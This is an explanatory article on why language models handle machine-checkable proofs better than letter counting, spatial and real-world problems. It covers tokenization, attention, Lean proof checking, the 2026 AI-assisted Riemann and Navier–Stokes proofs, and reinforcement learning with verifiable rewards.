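# Why AI models do better on checkable mathematical proofs than on counting, spatial and real-world problems

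## Kinds of mathematical task and how language models work on them

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are far better at some kinds of mathematical work than at others. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that several checking programs accepted every step. In May of the same year, the AI summaries above Google's search results put two p's in the word "Google". Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* described this and several similar errors.

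The two systems did very different amounts of work. A search summary is a few lines long and appears in moments, whereas Alpöge's work with AI produced over 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But full chatbots also miscounted letters in 2026. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, recalled that most models of 2024 got letter counts wrong about half the time, and found that ChatGPT still had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week in June 2026. A month later Li (2026), in *Can AI really do maths, or is it just guessing cleverly?*, described newer models that count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but sometimes fail on similar questions. Models had therefore improved at counting letters by mid-2026 but still made mistakes.

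### Seven kinds of task

Mathematical tasks make very different demands. The simplest to grade is the *short-answer problem*, whose answer is a number or expression, such as finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13. The grader only has to compare the submitted answer with the correct one, 9, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound argument.

A proof has no such final number to compare. An *informal proof* is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, such as Euclid's demonstration that there are infinitely many primes, and a person or another model has to read and judge it. A *formal proof* is written in a programming language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean in 2024, and its Gemini Deep Think wrote them in prose in 2025, solving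 five of the six problems. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Sang-il Oum explained that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove known theorems from scratch unless Lean's library already held them, whereas a human mathematician would cite them. Gemini Deep Think could cite them too. One result can also exist in both forms. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a finding that Claude had reached while attempting the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians read through the written argument, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version.

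The word "counting" covers two unrelated abilities. *Item counting* means saying how many letters, symbols or objects are present, such as how many r's are in "strawberry" (three). *Enumerative counting* means working out by argument how many mathematical objects satisfy a condition, such as how many different orders the letters of "strawberry" can be written in. Ten letters have 10! orders, and since the three r's are interchangeable, one divides by 3! to get 604,800. Writing out all these orders at one a second would take a week, so the task requires a formula and a reason to trust it, which makes it much more like a proof than like counting letters. It does use the number of r's as an input, so a model that misread the word as having two would apply the right method and get 1,814,400. But skill at one kind of counting is little evidence of skill at the other, and headlines saying that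 "AI cannot count" nearly always concern item counting.

*Spatial problems* involve position and shape. An example is counting all the blocks in a drawing of a stack, including the hidden ones. A *grounded problem* depends on facts about the world or a scene that its statement leaves out. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes one that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, put to several chatbots some months after the 2025 Olympiad. Weeraman needed to take a car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether it was better to walk or drive. The chatbots recommended walking, which is sensible if only the distance matters but would leave the car at home.

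The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies reasoning differently. It separates embodied reasoning, which depends on interaction with a physical environment, from all other reasoning, which it divides into informal and formal. "Informal" means intuitive judgment and "formal" means any rule-based handling of symbols, so neither word has the sense it has in "informal proof" or "formal proof". The survey classes letter counting as formal, along with logic, mathematics and code. That is reasonable as a description of the subject matter, but it also means that being formal in this sense cannot be what makes a task easy for a model.

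### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A language model receives text as *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary that commonly has a hundred thousand entries or more. A token is usually a piece of a word, and how a word is split depends on the system. Li gives "straw" and "berry" as one possible split of "strawberry", while Yank-Jacobs gives "st", "raw" and "berry". Neither split has a separate token for any r.

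The model then replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of typically thousands of numbers learned in training. The list for "berry" might begin 0.2, −1.3, 0.7. Tokens that people use in similar ways tend to have similar lists, so "berry" is closer to "fruit" than to "tax". The numbers don't explicitly record spelling. According to Shrivastava, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made this point about the Google errors, saying that the model handles an encoding of the word without its characters. The model can still learn that "berry" contains two r's from text that says so or spells the word out, much as it learns that Paris is in France. Tokens may therefore be only part of the problem. Yank-Jacobs doubts the usual explanation for this reason, since "strawberry" is a common word and its pieces should be familiar however a system splits it.

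Images raise the same difficulty, because a model that accepts pictures typically receives them as patches, each covering many pixels. The essay *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* describes a small trial in which Claude failed to solve a puzzle about a grid pattern from screenshots, but succeeded when it received the grid as text with one token per cell. Only the encoding differed, though a single puzzle proves little in general.

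Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a network design in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through *attention*. Attention is a weighted average. For the position it is working on, the model computes a score s for every position it may look at, including the position itself, and turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

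The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each position also offers a list of numbers v, computed from its embedding, and the output is the average of those lists under the weights:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

If a position gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens whose lists begin with 10, 0 and 5, the first number of the output is 7 + 0 + 0.5 = 7.5. In "Ana fed the horse before she rode it", a trained model can put most of the weight for "it" on "horse", which carries information about the horse to the position of "it". Training shapes the scores that determine these weights.

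Each *layer* consists of an attention step followed by a small network that processes each position separately. A large model stacks dozens of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. It therefore has the same number of layers for computing each token, however hard the question is. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work within those layers.

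A model can get around this limit by writing more tokens before its final answer. This intermediate reasoning is called a *chain of thought*. *AI systems still can't count*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces one for counting the r's in "strawberry". The model lists the letters one to a line, marks each r, keeps a running count and reports r's at positions 3, 8 and 9. Spelling the word out turns its hidden letters into separate tokens. Later steps can attend to the running count because it is in the text, so at each line the model only has to decide whether to add one.

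Long multiplication requires a model to keep track of intermediate results, because the later digits of the answer depend on earlier partial products. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models that reached less than 1% accuracy on such problems after standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). A model trained with "implicit chain of thought", a method that starts with written-out steps and gradually removes them, reached 100%. When the researchers examined this model's internals, they found that it had learned to keep track of the earlier results there. Models can evidently store partial results internally as well as in written steps. Many recent models write out such steps without being prompted to. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, attributed this to training on automatically checkable problems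 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A model can also hand the work to a *tool*, such as an interpreter that runs Python code. The model writes "strawberry".count("r"), the interpreter runs it, and the result, 3, is returned to the model as text. This makes counting items in typed text trivial, provided that the model calls the tool and copies the word correctly. A reader's comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) objected that such a test no longer measures problem-solving, since the model has only translated a question into code. The objection is fair if one wants to know what the network can do unaided, but it matters much less to someone who wants the right number. Products do not always use tools, and cost may be one reason. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024) remarked that calling a tool is substantially more expensive than generating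 an answer. Any score for counting or arithmetic therefore needs a note of whether the model answered at once, wrote out its steps or ran a program.

### Checkable, self-contained and easy

Discussions of what models can do often confuse three properties of a task. A task is *checkable by machine* if a program can accept or reject an answer by fixed rules. It is *self-contained* if its statement and standard theory together contain everything needed to solve it. The third property is whether people find the task easy. Each of the four tasks below has a different combination of these properties.

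| Task | Checkable by machine? | Self-contained? | Easy for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prove an Olympiad theorem in prose | No, a reader must judge it | Yes | No |
| Count the r's in "strawberry" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walk or drive to the repair shop? | Only against an answer that a person has supplied | No | Yes |

The third row shows that models don't always do well on tasks a machine can check. A one-line program can check a letter count, yet models have miscounted letters for years. Checkability allows a developer to train a model on a task or filter its answers, but developers may not have done either. The "self-contained" entry also needs qualifying, because a human reader can see every letter in the question, while a model working from "straw" and "berry" has to supply the spelling from what it learned in training.

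The task in the last row has one obvious answer but no general checker. Someone can write "drive" on an answer key, but no fixed procedure would produce the key for the next thousand questions of that kind, because each depends on a different fact about cars, shops or errands. Lean uses the same checker for every theorem, including those whose truth nobody yet knows.

### Human difficulty as the yardstick

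The pattern looks odd only because of the last column of the table. People expect a tool such as a calculator to do some things and not others. Models surprise them because they answer in fluent prose, as a person would, and a person who can prove theorems can also count letters. Karpathy, whom Metz credits with the phrase "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness, also made the comparison with humans in 2024, when he said that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically "by human standards".

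The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made this observation about computers in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that they could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because a billion years of natural selection have made people very good at them, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because people are still bad at it. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

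A task that is easy for a computer may not be easy for a neural network that runs on one. In the Chicago experiments, language models did very badly at multiplication, which is odd given Erdil's example.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. In the January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for difficulty to people and to machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly those on which people and machines differ. They pass over tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving these out makes it almost certain that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will appear negatively correlated. Computer vision was a standard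 example of the paradox, but people stopped citing it after a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan suggests distinguishing tasks instead by whether their domain is closed, with fully specified rules, or open; whether a verifier exists to give quick and accurate feedback; and how much knowledge of the world they require.

The criticism of the sampling seems right, and it applies to any list of amusing chatbot errors. Narayanan's distinctions also fit the top and bottom rows of the table, although he calls the closed domains where symbolic reasoning works "extremely narrow", which is hard to say of mathematics after the proofs of 2026. But letter counting fits neither his account nor Moravec's. Spelling is only a few thousand years old, so a billion years of evolution cannot explain why people find letter counting easy, and ordinary computer programs have never had trouble with it. Its rules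 are also as closed as those of chess, one line of code can check the answer, and the only outside knowledge it requires is how to spell. The cause of the errors must lie in the form in which the word reaches the model, how much work the model does before it answers, or what its developers chose to train it to do.

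## What a proof checker verifies and what it leaves open

A program can check a formal proof because no step depends on a reader's judgement. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition that the mathematician David Hilbert set out about a century ago. A formal proof is a finite list of statements that ends with the one being proved. Each statement in the list either belongs to a fixed set of *axioms*, which need no proof, or follows from two earlier statements, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new one.

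Suppose the axioms are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". Then this list proves C:

1. A (axiom)
2. A implies B (axiom)
3. B (from 1 and 2)
4. B implies C (axiom)
5. C (from 3 and 4)

To check line 5, a program only has to find B on line 3 and "B implies C" on line 4. The check is the same whatever A, B and C are about. Mathematicians do not write like this, and Nesterov knows of none who has tried to submit an article strictly in Hilbert's form. An ordinary proof is kept short by leaving out the steps that a trained reader can supply, but the reader then has to decide whether the missing steps exist.

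### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians adopted it later. Lean represents a proof as a single nested expression, the *proof term*, instead of Hilbert's list. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so applying it to a proof of A gives a proof of B, as Hilbert's rule would. A proof that some number has a certain property is a pair: the number and a proof that it has the property. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at the core of the system, works out which statement a term proves from the way the term is built, then compares that statement with the one the author claimed to prove.

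Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, m and n. The second and third lines assume that both are even. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so hm is the assumption that m = 2a for some a, and hn is the assumption that n = 2b for some b. The fourth line gives the conclusion, that m + n is twice some number c. Everything after "by" is the proof. The fifth line takes a number a from the first assumption, together with the fact ha that m = 2a, and the sixth does the same for b. The last line gives a + b as the required c, replaces m with 2a and n with 2b, then multiplies out 2(a + b).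 Both sides of the equation are now 2a + 2b, so Lean accepts the proof. If the last line had given a × b instead, Lean would have reported an error there.

Commands such as "obtain" and "rw" are *tactics*, small programs that assemble the proof term. A tactic can be arbitrarily complicated, and can even contain bugs, because the kernel checks the finished term. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. This design suits language models well, since a model can guess a step, read the error message and guess again. An author, human or machine, who made one mistake in every 10,000 lines would make about 1,700 in a work of 17 million lines. In a prose proof, a referee would have to find them all, whereas Lean rejects each faulty step until somebody repairs it.

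The kernel checks a proof only relative to its axioms, and Lean lets anyone add more, including false ones. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command "sorry" temporarily fills any gap so that people can work on the rest of a proof first. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have proved something, therefore includes a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. The list should contain only three, all of which most mathematicians use without comment. *Propext* makes two statements equal if they imply each other, *Classical.choice* picks an element from any collection that isn't empty, and *Quot.sound* makes related objects equal once they are grouped together.

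### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. This sum converges only for some values of s, but mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

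HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) follows the chronology in the four-page note that Levent Alpöge published with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Serious work began on 6 October 2026, and a combination of several techniques led to the breakthrough on 15 November. By the next day Alpöge and Claude had a more general version. Alpöge set the direction, but Claude contributed important ideas, some in areas that Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand. On 20 November he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge later apologised for a joke about the 250,000 pages that newspapers reported, so the line count is a better guide to the proof's size.

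The Lean and Mathlib communities checked it in one day. In a joint statement on 21 November, quoted by Mint, they certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists the four things they checked: that the formal problem is the right one, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is the expected one, and that the proof is valid. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of his own checks.

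unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that dozens of people compiled the files without an error. Two separate comparison tools then confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody had tailored it to the proof. Sutherland also found that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

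The kernel is software, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written kernels in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the Riemann proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of computation steps. The checkers worked on an export, a copy of the proof that cannot run code. Lean source files can execute commands while they compile, and a dishonest author could use these commands to interfere with the check. On 22 November Lean's official kernel was still checking the full export, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but none of the completed checks had found an error.

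The general version covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same pattern.

Even checking programs without bugs would accept a valid proof of some other theorem labeled as the Riemann hypothesis, so comparing the theorem's statement with Mathlib's was as necessary as running the programs. Understanding AI's conclusion that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time is therefore right only about the steps of the argument.

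### Whether the statement is the right one

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Someone might put it into Lean like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → n = p + q :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun hpq => absurd hpq.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The theorem is that there are numbers p and q such that, *if* both are prime, n is their sum. The last line picks 0 for both. Since 0 is not prime, the condition is false, so the claim holds for every n. The proof is valid but has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Replacing the arrow with a second ∧ gives the intended statement, for which this proof fails.

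Anyone who reads Lean would notice the misplaced arrow. Mistakes inside definitions are harder to see, because a theorem can look right even when one of its terms is defined in an unexpected way. The Lean community warns that someone can write a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Someone can also redefine the natural numbers and then announce a proof of what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

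A checked proof can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that depends on a default value. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Let r = 1/(N + 1). The claim is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A careful reader would object that r does not exist. But in Lean, the function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so N is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the equation.

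The same paper contains a proof that no program can always tell whether a text has a hole of this kind, even with an oracle for the halting problem (the question of whether a given program ever stops). This rules out an automatic translator that is never wrong and always returns a result. It is a much weaker obstacle to checking one particular statement. In the example, a line of argument was enough to show that N does not exist.

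There is good reason to trust the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's maintainers had checked it against the mathematics. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's statement excludes s = 1. HeadTopics reported that Sutherland also tested whether the new proof would yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible test of the definitions, because those statements probably wouldn't follow if the zeta function were defined incorrectly.

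Statements that no expert has vetted can be far worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find any without a fatal error. Meta had tried to check whether the translations were faithful, but relied mainly on other AI models.

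People can disagree about what a problem means even when experts have stated it carefully. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes is for settling whether smooth motion can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The official problem has four versions, and settling any of them qualifies for the prize. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026), OpenAI had proved the two in which an external force acts on the fluid. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the proof's route to eligibility "a controversial loophole". Lean can establish that fluid motion breaks down under a suitable force, but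 no proof checker can establish whether that was the question people cared about, because that depends on what they meant by it. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster have since announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, on the same day as the Riemann proof.

### When the paper and the code differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a 166-page paper and as a Lean library. About 10,000 AI agents spent 88 hours finding the argument, and another model then took 17 hours to produce the Lean version, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. In October Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that the proofs were different, so checking the library in Lean did not check the paper's proof.

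One discrepancy is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an equation in terms of its source, the function on the other side. In the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of the solution requires m + 4 derivatives of the source. The corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs split the source into waves and add up a bound over all frequencies k. The terms of the paper's sum shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which requires the extra derivative. A second discrepancy, in a bound on a pressure term, is larger. The formula is different, and the Lean version proves it without a theorem that the paper takes from the literature.

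In a small experiment, the same researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a true theorem with a false proof and asked for the proof in Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. That is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the original proof was sound. A system that revises its translation until it compiles in Lean will tend to repair or replace a bad argument, because a faithful translation of a bad argument never compiles.

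Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that the company also confirmed the discrepancy, and that the researchers had needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice it.

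OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the theorem still stands under it. Lean accepted the whole argument with the weaker lemma, so the weaker lemma must be enough. But if the paper's proof differs from the one Lean checked, Lean has not verified the proof people will read. Mathematicians often reuse lemmas from papers, and anyone who uses the four-derivative version of Lemma 8.6 has to verify it by hand.

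### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge's proof has no such mismatch, because he released no paper alongside the code. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem but cannot yet follow the argument. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told reporters that no human fully understands the proof, and called it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. According to International Business Times, early reviewers have identified one central idea, which is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures to the ordinary integers. Those conjectures include an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved in the 1970s. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft guide to the methods. As of December 2026, no journal had published a full human-readable account.

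A prose proof can be just as opaque. Two weeks after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes paper, the mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the paper was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. That same month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration arguing that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

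Mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need new ideas, and a proof that nobody can read does not yet supply any. But many papers also derive results by assuming the hypothesis is true. The results that assume only the versions Alpöge proved are now theorems without that assumption, whether or not the mathematicians who derived them understand his code.

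On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI help. Masullo had shared the draft with colleagues months earlier, and Understanding AI reported that they were still working through it. By then, the kernels had finished checking the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof.

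## How automatic checking is used in training and search

A developer can use a check that takes minutes to certify a finished proof, and can also run it millions of times on a model's attempts at smaller problems. The developer can then use the results to train the model or to decide which attempt to keep. This works with any *verifier*, which is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as Lean, an answer key or a set of tests for a computer program.

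### Training on verified answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* usually starts from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not yet practised solving problems for marks. The reward is simple. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it, an answer earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. One round of training goes like this:

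1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight. They differ because it picks tokens partly at random.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers become more probable and the tokens in below-average answers become less probable.

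The comparison produces a number called the *advantage*. In group relative policy optimization, a widely used method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the advantage of answer j is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − μ) / σ

where Rⱼ is the answer's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes σ by averaging the squared distances from the mean over the whole group. If one answer in eight is correct, μ is 0.125 and σ is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125/0.331, about −0.38. If seven of the eight were correct, the single wrong answer would get −2.65 and each correct one +0.38. Training therefore reacts most strongly to whatever is unusual in the group.

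Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer includes a false start that the model later abandoned, training reinforces the false start too. The method stops rewarding a token's rise in probability beyond a set limit, often 20% per update, to prevent one lucky answer from changing the model too much.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will get all eight answers wrong 92% of the time. The model also learns nothing when a problem is so easy that every answer is right (*RePO*, 2025). Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept 9,597 proof problems that NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3 Ultra had solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

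Developers can also raise the difficulty gradually. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained a small model to spell words backwards. They began with three-letter words and made the words longer whenever the model's accuracy passed 70%. This model learned faster than one trained on words of every length from the start, and it finished with higher accuracy even on the longest words.

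### Searching with and without a verifier

A verifier also helps after training. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. A system that uses this model can therefore solve the problem about 95% of the time, with 300 times the computation of a single attempt, if it can identify a successful attempt.

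The formula assumes that p is the chance of solving this particular problem. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its average success rate is also 1%, but it will still solve only 1% of the problems after 300 attempts at each. Real models fall between these two cases. On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Moshkov and colleagues doubled the number of attempts per problem from 128 to 256, and the total score rose only from 135 to 139 out of 210. When they used about the same computation for 64 attempts from a differently trained version of the model, the score rose to 159. The different version helped more because one model's attempts tend to fail on the same problems.

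About three of the 300 attempts are correct, but without a verifier nothing identifies them. *Majority voting* chooses the most common final answer. It works well if the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, but three correct answers will lose to any wrong answer that appears four times. Voting also doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

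Another model can act as judge instead. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. From the 300 attempts, it will accept three correct answers and about 15 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a one in six chance of being right. Correct answers are rarer on harder problems, so the judge has to be more accurate.

### Whether training adds ability or reliability

A model's *pass@k* is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues used it to ask whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. For example, a base model might solve problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, but after training solve A 90% of the time and B never. Its average score with one attempt at each problem would rise from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each,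 the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

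A base model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes reach the right number by a bad argument. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure training helped at every number of attempts k. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. Of 25 hard grade-school problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. This is good evidence that guessing mattered little on those problems, but guessing may matter more on harder ones, where they could check only a handful.

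Stojanovski and colleagues found gains that look more like new ability. Reasoning Gym, their library of over 100 automatically checked tasks, includes algebra, geometry, puzzles and games. After training on other games, a small model's score on a held-out game rose from 0% to 3.3%. Training only on algorithmic tasks raised a model's geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. However, the result for games comes from three runs on 50 problems. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would score zero in 150 attempts about 22% of the time, so the 0% score does not show that the model was incapable before training. Some of the early improvement came from learning to format answers as the checker required.

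*The Invisible Leash* (2025) mostly supports Yue and colleagues, concluding that current methods mainly preserve what the base model can already do. It also reports the counterargument that this pattern may appear only in subjects on which the base model was already heavily trained, such as mathematics. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the groups with no correct answer, since these contain no successful reasoning to reinforce. It proposes adding outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, so that the model sometimes succeeds.

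The evidence suggests that standard training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, at least in models of the size researchers tested in 2025. But reliability matters a great deal in mathematics. If each step of a 1,000-step argument has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it is correct 37% of the time. Training can therefore make long proofs practical even if the model learns no new kind of step.

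### How AlphaProof made its own practice problems

Lean is an excellent verifier, but people had written too little mathematics in it to train a model on. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how Google DeepMind addressed this shortage for AlphaProof by training a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the problems ranged from middle-school to Olympiad level and yielded about 80 million formal statements. *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025), Nature Asia's summary of the paper DeepMind published in Nature that November, gives the same total.

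The translator only had to produce statements, because AlphaProof's task was to find the proofs. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. It could still train on a false statement by trying to disprove it, and Lean could check the disproof.

A mistranslation is much more serious when a formal statement must represent a particular problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems in Lean, that found systematic differences between the formal statements and the original problems. People translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof.

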